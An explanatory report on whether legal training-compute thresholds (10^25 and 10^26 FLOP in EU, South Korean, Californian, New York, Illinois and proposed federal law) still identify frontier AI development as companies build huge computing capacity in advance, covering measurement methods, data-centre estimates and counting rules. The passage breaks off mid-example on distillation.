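# Whether training-compute thresholds still identify frontier AI development when computing capacity is built before training

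## What training-compute thresholds are and what they are meant to identify

A training-compute threshold is an amount of computation, set in law, above which an artificial intelligence (AI) model or the company that builds it comes under special duties, such as notifying a regulator or publishing a safety plan. The amount is measured by counting the arithmetic operations, such as additions and multiplications, used to train the model. The threshold is usually 10^25 or 10^26 operations (a one followed by 25 or 26 zeros). The European Union, South Korea and three American states have enacted such thresholds.

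Legislators use training-compute thresholds to identify "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable current general-purpose models and the work of building them. This assumes that frontier work takes the form of one very large training run. Companies now build very large computing capacity before any particular run, so they can cross a threshold within days of starting, or do frontier work without any single model crossing it. Whether a fixed number still works in these cases depends on what legislators wanted it to identify, which is less clear than the precise figures make it seem.

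### Training runs and the operations in them

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a particular structure. Training repeatedly exposes the model to data and adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. In pre-training, the model learns general abilities from a large and varied body of data, much of it text from the public web. Post-training is any later training, such as fine-tuning on narrower data and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens behaviour that scores well.

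Inference is running a trained model to produce outputs, without changing its parameters. One request takes far less computation than a training run. But the combined computation for all of a popular model's requests can exceed the training total by several orders of magnitude, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal. Thresholds concern training, though laws differ on exactly which operations count.

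Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point. FLOP measure the total number of operations, which the law-journal article compares to the distance a car has travelled, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures a chip's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives a worked example using Nvidia's A100, an AI chip with a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second. One A100 running at that speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, 10^25 operations take roughly 53,000 chip-weeks and 10^26 take 530,000. A developer with 10,000 such chips would need at least a year to reach 10^26, and one with 100,000 could do it in a little over five weeks.

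Even specialists confuse total operations with operations per second. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of frontier AI laws, expands FLOPs as operations "per second", and so does ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a law firm's guide. The thresholds in these laws count total operations, not the speed of the hardware, so the same hardware can stay below or exceed them depending on how long it runs.

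### The argument for counting operations

Heim and Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford and the European New School of Digital Studies, give a detailed case for thresholds. Reduced to its steps, it runs like this:

1. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable.
2. More capable models can do more harm.
3. Developers and regulators can measure training compute early and cheaply.
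4. So regulators can use training compute to select the models that deserve closer scrutiny.

The link between compute and capability rests on scaling laws, regularities that researchers found by training models of many sizes. As compute, data and parameters increase together, a model's loss (its average prediction error) falls along a fairly smooth curve. Regulators care about what a model can do, not loss as such, and abilities follow this curve only loosely. While OpenAI was developing GPT-3, early versions scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, and performance then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps are an artefact of scoring answers as either right or wrong. In either case, a compute figure is a rough guide to a model's general level and is little help in determining which abilities it has.

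Scaling laws hold only for a given way of building and training models, and those methods improve. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute about every nine months. A fixed number of operations therefore produces a more capable model each year.

Heim and Koessler see two ways capability can lead to harm. First, many useful abilities are also dangerous. A model that is good at finding flaws in software can help repair it or break into it. Second, people use capable models more widely and rely on them more heavily, so a failure has larger consequences. American legislators had mostly extreme cases in mind. Illinois's statute, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq, defines catastrophic risk by outcomes such as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The argument here is only that capable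 models *can* do more harm. The harm they actually do depends on who uses them and on how well society can absorb an attack or an accident, and a count of operations doesn't measure either.

Compute is useful as a legal criterion mostly for practical reasons. Developers have to plan large training runs, so they can estimate the total compute before they start. A cloud company that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing the developer's trade secrets. Because large runs are expensive, a high threshold does not cover universities and small firms. A developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold will also generally end up with a weaker model, which limits the benefit of evasion.

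Heim and Koessler concede that other measures, including tests of a model's capabilities, track risk better than compute does, but object that those measures come late or cost too much. Nobody can test a model before it exists or count its users before release. The case for compute therefore rests on timing and price, and it would weaken if capability tests became cheap or if compute became hard to estimate in advance.

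Developers have no standard method for measuring training compute, so for a model just under a legal threshold, the choice of method determines whether the law applies. Heim and Koessler think the lack of a standard matters little, because the largest runs were growing about fourfold a year and differences in method are small by comparison. That is reasonable for describing a trend, but not for deciding whether the law covers a particular model.

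### A first filter

Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for a model's capabilities and "an even cruder proxy" for the risk of large-scale harm. They want regulators to use it as an initial filter. When a model crosses the threshold, they argue, the government should know about it and the company should have to put effort into understanding what it has built. The results of that work, above all tests of the model's capabilities, should then determine which safeguards the company must adopt. Regulators may also require precautionary safeguards based on the threshold alone, provided that the company can drop them if they prove unnecessary.

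Treating a threshold as a filter answers a good part of the criticism. Hooker (2024), whom Heim and Koessler discuss, questions compute as a proxy for risk and warns that thresholds may quickly become obsolete. A loose correlation between compute and risk is too weak to establish that a model is dangerous, but it can be enough for a filter, which has to catch most of the models that matter without catching too many others to examine more closely. Heim and Koessler do accept that legislators should update the threshold and add other metrics as the technology changes.

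### The laws and their numbers

The 10^26 threshold comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued on October 30, 2023. The order required companies to report training runs above it to the government, and separately to report very large computing clusters. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president some powers over industry. Companies had begun to report by the end of January 2024, according to Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024), though a Commerce Department spokesperson declined to name them. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025.

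Lawmakers kept using the 10^26 threshold after the order ended. California adopted it in September 2025 in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York in December 2025 in the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois in July 2026 in SB 315. A Utah bill with the same threshold died in the state senate in 2026 (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives on July 23, 2026 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), also uses it. By December 2026 the act was one of three serious federal proposals, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), and its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, had announced a revised version. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) sets out the duties in the July version.

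The European Union set its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than that is presumed to pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for dangers on a large scale. The European Commission can also designate models trained with less compute as posing systemic risk.

South Korea also uses a training-compute threshold, though not on its own. Its AI Basic Act and the accompanying decree took effect on January 22, 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), working from the ministry's notice of the decree, describes systems trained with at least 10^26 operations as "high-performance AI" with safety duties. ZwillGen's guide adds that a system must also meet other criteria, including that it represents the state of the art, which would make the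 compute figure necessary but not sufficient. These criteria may explain why the Korean government believed that no existing model met the bar when the law took effect, as reported in Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*.

| Instrument | Line (operations) | Legal effect of crossing it | Status in December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 | Notify the government; report on security and on the results of safety tests | Revoked January 2025 | Heim and Koessler |
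| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk; notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents | In force since August 2024 | Heim and Koessler |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act and decree | At least 10^26, plus further criteria | Risk management plan, user protection, reporting | In force since January 2026 | Cooley; ZwillGen |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Transparency reports and incident reports; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Enacted September 2025 | Mondaq |
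| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Safety framework, transparency and incident reports | Enacted December 2025 | Mondaq |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 | As in California, plus yearly outside audits of large developers | Signed July 2026; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Mondaq |
| US FRONTIER Act (July version) | More than 10^26 | Transparency and incident reports; audits and outside verification for bigger developers | Pending in Congress; under revision | Office of Rep. Lori Trahan |

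These laws mostly use the threshold as Heim and Koessler recommend, to trigger reporting and assessment. They do not forbid anyone to train a model of a given size. Other recent American measures do not count operations. A voluntary federal scheme from June 2026 relies on classified tests of a model's hacking abilities, as Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* explains. The AI Kill Switch Act, a pending House bill, covers systems whose training would cost over $100 million at US cloud prices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

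### California's revenue test

SB 53 combines a compute threshold with a revenue test. It defines a "frontier developer" as someone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The California Department of Technology, which reproduces these definitions in full, must review them every year. Illinois copied this arrangement. It requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when releasing a new model, but only large ones must also publish a safety framework and submit to audits.

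The revenue test applies only to companies that have already met the compute test, so it cannot bring any other company under the law. A company with $5 billion in sales whose biggest model took 9 × 10^25 operations has no duties under it. A start-up with no sales that trains a model with twice the threshold compute has the basic duties but not the heavier ones, however much money its investors have given it. The test uses the previous year's revenue, so a company whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2026 becomes "large" in 2027.

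*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the federal bill, complained that an earlier draft with revenue-only thresholds would let a rich laboratory without revenue train frontier models without any obligations under the bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) addresses this by setting no minimum revenue for its lowest tier, as California's law already did. For the higher tiers, it adds a test of spending on AI development but also requires revenue ($1 billion in spending and $50 million in revenue over three years for the first of them), so a laboratory without revenue would stay in the lowest tier however much it spent.

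### A model, a developer or an activity

California's law uses a single training-compute threshold to identify models, companies, and training in progress. A "frontier model" is a trained set of parameters, which a company can release and a thief can copy. A "frontier developer" is a company. Because the law covers a person who has "initiated the training of" a frontier model, it also applies during training, before a finished model exists.

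A count of training operations is best suited to classifying models, because it measures the computation used to train a particular model. The EU's rule uses the count this way. It presumes that a model above its compute threshold poses systemic risk, and the provider's duties follow from that presumption.

Training-compute thresholds identify frontier developers only indirectly. A company comes under the law when it trains one model above the threshold, which is taken as a sign that the company does frontier work. The sign is reliable as long as every frontier company trains at least one model of that size. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that legislators should target large developers directly, as American law does with banks and insurers. They point out that powerful AI systems now combine several models with other software, and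 that part of their capability comes from the computing power that runs them. A description of any one model, including its training compute, leaves that out and may soon be out of date. Several duties in the state laws, such as whistleblower protection, also make more sense for a company than for a model.

An activity under way is the hardest of these targets to identify by counting operations, because the total is known only when training stops. Until then, there is only a plan or a forecast. Executive Order 14110 covered "planned" as well as ongoing work, and California's definition depends on how much computing power the developer "intends to use". This lets a duty begin early, at a point that differs between laws. It also loses some of the appeal of compute as a measure, because a cloud provider can confirm how many operations a customer has run but not what the customer plans to do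 next month. California's legislature seems to have recognized this difficulty, since it requires the Department of Technology, when reviewing the definitions, to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify this.

### Under-inclusion and over-inclusion

A training-compute threshold can fail to cover something legislators meant it to cover (under-inclusion) or cover something they did not mean it to (over-inclusion). Identifying either error requires knowing the threshold's purpose as well as its number.

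SB 53 states the purpose of its compute threshold separately from the figure. The department has to recommend changes so that "frontier model" applies to models at the frontier of AI development, and "frontier developer" to developers "who are themselves at the frontier". Suppose a company trains 20 models at 5 × 10^25 operations each, and the best of them matches any rival's model. The company has used 10^27 operations in all, ten times the legal figure, but the law covers neither the company nor its best model. By the statute's own standard, the law is under-inclusive in both respects. Now suppose another company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and that model is well behind the leaders. The law is then over-inclusive, because it covers both the model and its maker.

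Heim and Koessler describe setting a threshold as a trade-off between covering too much with a low threshold and missing too much with a high one, and say that nobody knows precisely how much risk comes with a given amount of compute. Adjusting the threshold works well when compute and capability are closely correlated. When they aren't, many harmless models fall above the threshold while dangerous ones fall below it, and a legislator who moves it to reduce one error increases the other.

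The two kinds of error also differ in their consequences. If crossing the threshold leads only to a notification and some tests, including a model by mistake creates some paperwork for its developer and some work for the regulator, and the tests should then show that it needs no more attention. A model wrongly excluded is never tested. This favours a low threshold, but less so as legislators attach more obligations to it, since a yearly audit is a much greater burden for a small company than paperwork. The European Union and South Korea have each supplemented the compute threshold. The European Commission can designate smaller models, which addresses under-inclusion. To address over-inclusion, South Korea also requires that a system be state of the art, though this is much harder to judge in advance than the number of operations.

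## Three measures: compute used, cluster speed and total capacity

"Compute" can mean the number of calculations used to train a model, the speed of the machines that did them, or the total number of machines available to a company. AI laws mostly set their thresholds on the number of calculations, while news of the AI building boom is nearly always about the machines. Converting between these measures requires assumptions, and different reasonable assumptions can change the result by a factor of two or more.

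### What each measure counts

Run-level compute is the total FLOP counted under a legal rule as used to train one model. The developer has the best records but no final figure until training ends. In its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) accepts estimates with an error of up to 30% of the reported figure, partly because developers make some estimates before training ends. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold.

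Cluster speed is the maximum FLOP/s of a set of chips with network links fast enough for them to work on one job. The operator knows it as soon as the machines are in place, and it stays the same whether the chips are training a model, serving customers or idle. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) says that regulatory proposals often cite 10^20 FLOP/s for a cluster. That is roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The paper adds that memory speed and the links between chips also limit what a cluster can do in practice, but considers those measures too complex and variable for a clear legal trigger.

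Compute capacity is all the computing power a company owns or can rent, across every site and use. The chips don't have to be linked, and many may never be used for training. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the peak performance of one H100 chip, which lets analysts add up different makes of chip. Companies sometimes disclose electrical power instead, as OpenAI did for its data centres. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, converts OpenAI's figure to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If all that hardware were used only for training, it could perform around 2 × 10^28 operations in a year, enough for about 200 training runs of 10^26 operations each.

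Part of a company's future capacity is known years ahead because data centres take so long to build. In the United States, a project takes about 24 months on average to go from approval to running chips, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). The chips, the most expensive part, typically arrive last, so an observer can see a building and its power supply long before anyone can confirm what hardware is inside.

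The harder problem with capacity is deciding which company to credit with it. Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. But Epoch AI notes that Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has no access to a large portion of them, because Google rents them to other firms or uses them internally for other purposes. Cloud partners own virtually all the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. At one site in Memphis, SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, owns 276,000 H100-equivalents, and in May 2026 Anthropic signed an agreement to use all of them (Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* records both). These chips count toward SpaceXAI's total if capacity is assigned by owner and toward Anthropic's if it is assigned by user, so a tally that mixes the two methods can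 count them twice.

### From chips to operations

One formula connects the hardware to the total:

run-level compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

The European Commission applies the same formula to a small language model that took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s to train. At a peak of 989 trillion operations per second per chip and 50% utilisation, the training run used about 6.5 × 10^23 operations. If the number of chips changes during a run, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results.

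A chip's peak speed depends on numerical precision, the number of bits (binary digits) it uses for each number. Fewer bits record less detail but allow faster arithmetic. An H100 peaks at about 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's data sheet lists an 8-bit figure of 3,958 trillion, which assumes "sparsity", a feature that speeds up calculations containing many zeros and is generally irrelevant for training. Clark, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, remarks that the sheet doesn't explain this and that "you just have to know". Mistaking this figure for the 16-bit peak can overstate the chip's speed by a factor of four.

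Precision also affects how soon a developer reaches the legal threshold, because the European Commission tells developers to count operations equally whatever their precision. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, with the same chips and utilisation, reaches it in half the time.

Utilisation is the share of the theoretical maximum that a job achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend some time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Clark assumes 40% for a well-run job on H100s and cites Google's figure of about 46% for its PaLM model. The Commission's examples use 50%.

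An H100 has a 16-bit peak of roughly 10^15 operations per second. At 40% utilisation, each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, and a cluster of 100,000 performs 4 × 10^19. That cluster would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to perform 10^26 operations, and just under three days to perform 10^25. Reaching 10^26 would take about 39 days at 30% utilisation and 23 days at 50%.

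Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) forecast that Colossus 2, a second and far larger Memphis site that xAI was then building, would have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026. If all of that capacity were used for one job under the same assumptions, it would pass the 10^25 FLOP threshold in about five hours and the 10^26 FLOP threshold in about 50.

Those times may be too long. Epoch AI defines its H100-equivalent by the 8-bit peak, 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second, and believes that most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers. At that peak and 40% utilisation, the 50 hours become 25 and the 29 days become 15. The longer times are still a reasonable default, though approximate, because large jobs lose time in ways the formula leaves out.

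The total doesn't depend on the hardware. For a common type of language model, the Commission's second method is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads) and then by six. A model with one trillion parameters, trained on 16.7 trillion tokens, takes about 10^26 operations whether training lasts two days or a year. A regulator who sees only the total can't tell how quickly the developer could repeat the training run.

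### Epoch AI's estimates of the largest sites

Few companies publish what their data centres contain, so most public figures for the largest sites are estimates. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the group's researchers find a site through news reports, company statements or satellite images, then follow its construction in later images. AI chips give off so much heat that the cooling equipment usually stands outside the building or on its roof, where satellites can photograph it. A statistical model uses the equipment's type, size and number of fans to estimate how much heat it can remove, and so how much power the computers inside can draw. Researchers can check this estimate against local records, since operators normally need an air-quality permit for backup diesel generators, and the permit documents can give the generators' number and size.

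Epoch AI then estimates the number of chips by dividing the site's electrical power for computing by the power each chip needs, including its share of the surrounding equipment. If the type of chip is unknown, Epoch AI infers it from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. Multiplying the number of chips by the chip's peak 8-bit speed gives the site's speed, and dividing that by the H100's peak 8-bit speed gives the number of H100-equivalents. Some of this estimation was unnecessary at Colossus 2 because SpaceX disclosed a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200 processors in a stock-market filing. Epoch AI counts that cluster as 278,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2.5 per processor.

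Epoch AI's latest figures cover 99 data centres. The table lists the five largest by computing speed and how long each would take to reach 10^26 operations if the whole site worked on one training run. These times assume 10^15 FLOP/s per H100-equivalent and 40% utilisation.

| Site | Owner | Users | H100-equivalents | Computing power (MW) | Hours to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,475,000 | 1,246 | 47 |
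| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 824 | 68 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 818,000 | 1,037 | 85 |
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 770,000 | 676 | 90 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 | 90 |

Power draw alone is a poor guide to a cluster's computing speed. New Carlisle draws a quarter more power than Stargate Abilene but has a fifth less computing speed. New Carlisle uses Amazon's own Trainium chips, while Abilene uses Nvidia's.

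Epoch AI calculates that the record computing capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In September 2024 the largest site was Colossus 1, with 100,000 H100-equivalents, which on the same assumptions would have needed 29 days to reach 10^26. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is far down the current ranking, but it could reach 10^26 in roughly a month. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that it has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

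Epoch AI bases its power estimates largely on photographs of cooling fans. Where it had another figure for comparison, its cooling model gave between 77% and 118% of that figure. Epoch AI thinks its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For Colossus 2, errors within that range would put the crossing time anywhere from 34 to 66 hours, before allowing for mistakes about the chips. Larger errors also occur, as when researchers mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and the model gave 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

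The forecasts have been more accurate about size than about dates. The 2025 forecast of 1.4 million H100-equivalents for Colossus 2 was close to the current estimate of 1.475 million, although both numbers come from Epoch AI. The group also expected the site's total power, including cooling, to pass one gigawatt in February 2026. But Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the computers' share at 490 megawatts in early April and 946 in mid-June, so the site probably passed one gigawatt two to four months late. The expected completion of Microsoft's Wisconsin site has slipped further, from September 2027 to the second quarter of 2028. A regulator could use such records to estimate how much capacity is coming and plan for it, but not to predict the month in which a company could start a large run.

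Incomplete coverage is a bigger problem than inaccuracy. Epoch AI estimates that its database holds 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. Smaller sites are hard to find and could together hold significant capacity. Images of a site's roof also don't show who is using the chips or for what. Deals between AI companies and cloud providers are often secret, so the user can remain unknown even if the count of a site's hardware is perfect.

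### Why a whole site rarely works on one run

The crossing times for whole sites are lower limits because a training run may not use every chip. A data centre can run many jobs at once or divide its chips between several users, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Three companies share Colossus 2. A developer also needs chips to serve customers and run experiments. A site with recent Nvidia chips and 100 megawatts of power brings in nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Colossus 2 has about twelve times that power, so an operator that uses the whole site for one training run gives up a lot of income.

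Physical obstacles can also keep a data centre's total capacity from being used for one job. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data centre if they are close together, generally within 10 kilometres, and have the same operator or hardware owner. These buildings may not be connected by a network that would let them work on the same job. Operators also install chips in stages. SpaceX's filing describes a first cluster at Colossus 2, a second with a newer type of processor, and then a further expansion. Maintenance and idle time also reduce use, and the average power draw of these sites is typically 60–80% of what they could use.

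At a site this large, though, none of this delays the crossing much. The first cluster at Colossus 2 would reach 10^26 in about ten days, and a tenth of the whole site, at its current size, would take just under three weeks. Sharing does affect how much an outsider can infer. Someone who knows that a site has 1.475 million H100-equivalents knows the maximum speed of a run there, but has no evidence that any run took place.

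### Three companies in three different orders

Three invented companies show how far the measures can diverge. The first is a hosting company with one million linked H100s at a single site, which it uses only to run other people's finished models for customers. The second is a small developer that trains one model on its 10,000 H100s without a break for a year. The third is a large developer that owns no chips. It rents 15 separate clusters of 100,000 H100s each from cloud companies, and its biggest training run occupies one of them for 20 days. It uses the other clusters to serve customers, run experiments and train smaller models.

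| Company | Largest training run (FLOP) | Fastest cluster (FLOP/s) | Compute capacity (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting company | 0 | 10^21 | 1,000,000 |
| Small developer | 1.3 × 10^26 | 10^19 | 10,000 |
| Large developer that rents | 7 × 10^25 | 10^20 | 1,500,000 |

The small developer has the largest training run, the hosting company has the fastest cluster, and the large developer has the most total capacity. A law with a threshold of 10^26 operations covers only the small developer, which has at most 1% as much hardware as either of the other companies and needed more than nine months to reach the threshold. A year is a very long time for one training run, and the model could well be behind the leading models by the end of it.

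The hosting company has trained nothing, so a rule about training correctly excludes it, even though its customers' requests may use more than 10^28 operations in a year, a hundred times the threshold. A rule based on cluster speed would cover the company. That is over-inclusive if lawmakers want to know who is developing frontier models, but less clearly so if they want to know who could start at short notice, because this cluster could perform 10^26 operations in about 69 hours.

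The company that rents is the hardest case to handle and the most realistic, since OpenAI and Anthropic get nearly all their computing power this way. Its largest run is below 10^26, so a run-level threshold misses it. Its fastest cluster is only a tenth as fast as the hosting company's. It ranks first only on total capacity, and only if the rule counts rented chips. A rule based on ownership would count this developer as having no computing power and divide its 1.5 million chips among the companies that own them.

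The measures constrain one another, mainly because capacity limits how much compute a developer can use in a given time. To reach 10^26 operations within 90 days at 40% utilisation, a developer needs about 32,000 H100s. If a company can't buy or rent that many, a regulator can rule out such a run for the next three months. But if the company has fifty times as many, the regulator still has to find out how it is using them.

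## Which computation counts toward a model's total

Many operations performed on a developer's chips never shape a model the developer releases. The chips also run experiments, generate training data, score answers and test finished versions. Calculating the total for a training run therefore requires a rule for assigning operations to models. The European Union's rule is fairly detailed, while California's is one sentence long.

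### Where a model begins and ends

Under the definition of a frontier model in California's SB 53, as reproduced by the state's Department of Technology, a model's total includes "computing for the original training run" and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. Post-training therefore clearly counts, but the definition has no criteria for what makes a training run original or a modification material, and no method for calculating the total. The department could propose more detail in its first review, due by January 1, 2027.

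The EU's AI Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) turn this into a general rule that providers (the companies that put models on the market) should count all compute that contributed or will contribute to a model's capabilities. The Commission's *General FAQ* says the guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since August 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) mentions 2026 guidelines, but it dates them both April 28 and July 18 and describes no change in what counts. It may have the year wrong, since the Commission issued the 2025 guidelines on July 18, 2025, so it is weak evidence of a revision.

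The Commission considers a model to begin with its large pre-training run, and treats everything the same provider does to it afterwards as part of the same model. A provider that uses 7 × 10^24 operations for pre-training and then makes five updates of 8 × 10^23 each has reached 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold even though no single stage exceeds it. If the provider instead trains a new model from scratch, the count restarts at zero.

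The rules become harder to apply when a second company does the later work. Suppose one developer publishes the parameters of a model that took 9 × 10^25 operations to train, and another fine-tunes it with 2 × 10^25. The model's total is now 1.1 × 10^26, enough to make it a frontier model in California. But neither company has used that much computing power itself or intended to, so on a literal reading of SB 53, neither is a frontier developer.

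Under a separate EU rule, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Here a third is 3 × 10^25, so the second company does not become a provider. If it cannot know or estimate the original total, however, and the model already poses systemic risk, the Commission instead uses a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The second company would exceed that lower limit and become a provider.

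### California and the EU, item by item

| Computation | California SB 53 | EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning updates | Counts | Counts |
| Attempts the model makes during reinforcement learning | Probably counts as "reinforcement learning" | No mention, but the general rule suggests that it counts |
| Generating synthetic data | No mention | Counts, including discarded samples, unless the data are public |
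| Discarded runs and experiments | No mention; probably not part of the "original training run" | Do not count if they helped only through what people learned |
| Training models that the developer later merges | No mention; merging may be a "material modification" | Counts for every model in the merger |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | No mention | Does not count |
| Training a reward model, which scores answers | No mention | Does not count |
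| Evaluations and safety tests | No mention | Do not count |

The uncertainty about reinforcement learning could matter most, because producing the model's attempts at a task, called rollouts, can take more computation than training on them. Training on one token takes about six operations per parameter: two for the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, and four for the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters. Producing a rollout takes only forward passes. If the developer trains on every rollout, producing them adds about a third to the count. If it trains on one in ten, producing them takes more than three times as much computation as the training.

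AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is an extreme case of a model that used more computation to generate its training data than to learn from it. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a series commissioned by the EU's Joint Research Centre, that it used 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each move in self-play and only about 10^11 to learn from it. Counting only the learning would miss more than 99% of the computation. They would count self-play, because the games depend on the model's current state and would be of little use for training another model.

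By the same reasoning, Erben and colleagues would exclude the computation used to generate synthetic data that any developer could reuse, though they concede that the AI Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. The Commission includes this computation, so a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten must count the computation for all 100. Publicly available synthetic data are exempt because a developer may be unable to distinguish them from other public material. A developer could therefore apparently lower its model's total by publishing the data it generated. The Commission's guidelines leave open whether the computation for a dataset used for three models counts in full toward each.

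The European Commission does not count experiments toward a model's total if they help only through what people learned from them, even if they led to a better training method. This exemption does not apply if part of a discarded run ends up in the final model. For example, when a developer starts a new run from old parameters, the Commission counts the computation used to train those parameters.

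The Commission counts computation for merged models more strictly than its outside experts would. If a developer trains ten models with 10^25 operations each and combines them into a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token, the Commission's guidelines add the figures to get 10^26. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest figure, 10^25, because a combination of existing models does not necessarily have new abilities. They admit that a developer could use this rule to hide computation by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones. Adding the figures prevents that, but it probably overstates how capable the merged model is.

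### Calculating the total in two ways

Once a developer knows what to count, it can calculate the total from the model (six times the parameters times the training tokens) or from the hardware (the number of chips times peak speed, utilisation and time). The first formula applies to dense models, which use every parameter for every token. For a mixture-of-experts model, the developer counts only the parameters active for each token.

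Take a dense model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion training tokens:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations

The developer's records show that 60,000 H100 chips worked on it for 50 days, or 4.32 million seconds, at 42% utilisation:

60,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × (4.32 × 10^6) × 0.42 ≈ 1.08 × 10^26 operations

The model is below California's threshold by one method and above it by the other.

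Part of the gap comes from operations that the short formula omits, chiefly those relating the tokens in a text to one another, whose number grows with the length of the text. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, according to Erben and colleagues, the short formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 and a fuller calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. Hardware records can include too much, because chips repeat work after a failure, run evaluations during training, and recalculate intermediate results to save memory. The Commission excludes evaluations and this recalculation, so a raw hardware total is likely to be too high for its purposes.

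Agreement between the methods can also be misleading. Engineers often calculate utilisation by comparing the tokens processed per second with the maximum the hardware could process, given the model's design. A hardware total that uses this figure relies on an estimate of operations per token, so it isn't an independent check.

Erben and colleagues compared the methods for 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough information and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They propose that developers report both results and that regulators use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. In the example, the geometric mean is 9.8 × 10^25, just below California's threshold. The Commission asks for only one estimate, by any method that stays within its 30% margin of error.

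### A teacher and its student

A distilled model's total depends heavily on the counting rule. Suppose a company trains a teacher model using 2 × 10^26 operations, then trains a student model on its outputs using 10^25 operations. The teacher is dense and has one trillion parameters. The student has 100 billion parameters and trains on 16.7 trillion tokens, a tenth of which the teacher generated. Generating those tokens took another 3.3 × 10^24 operations, at two operations per parameter per token.

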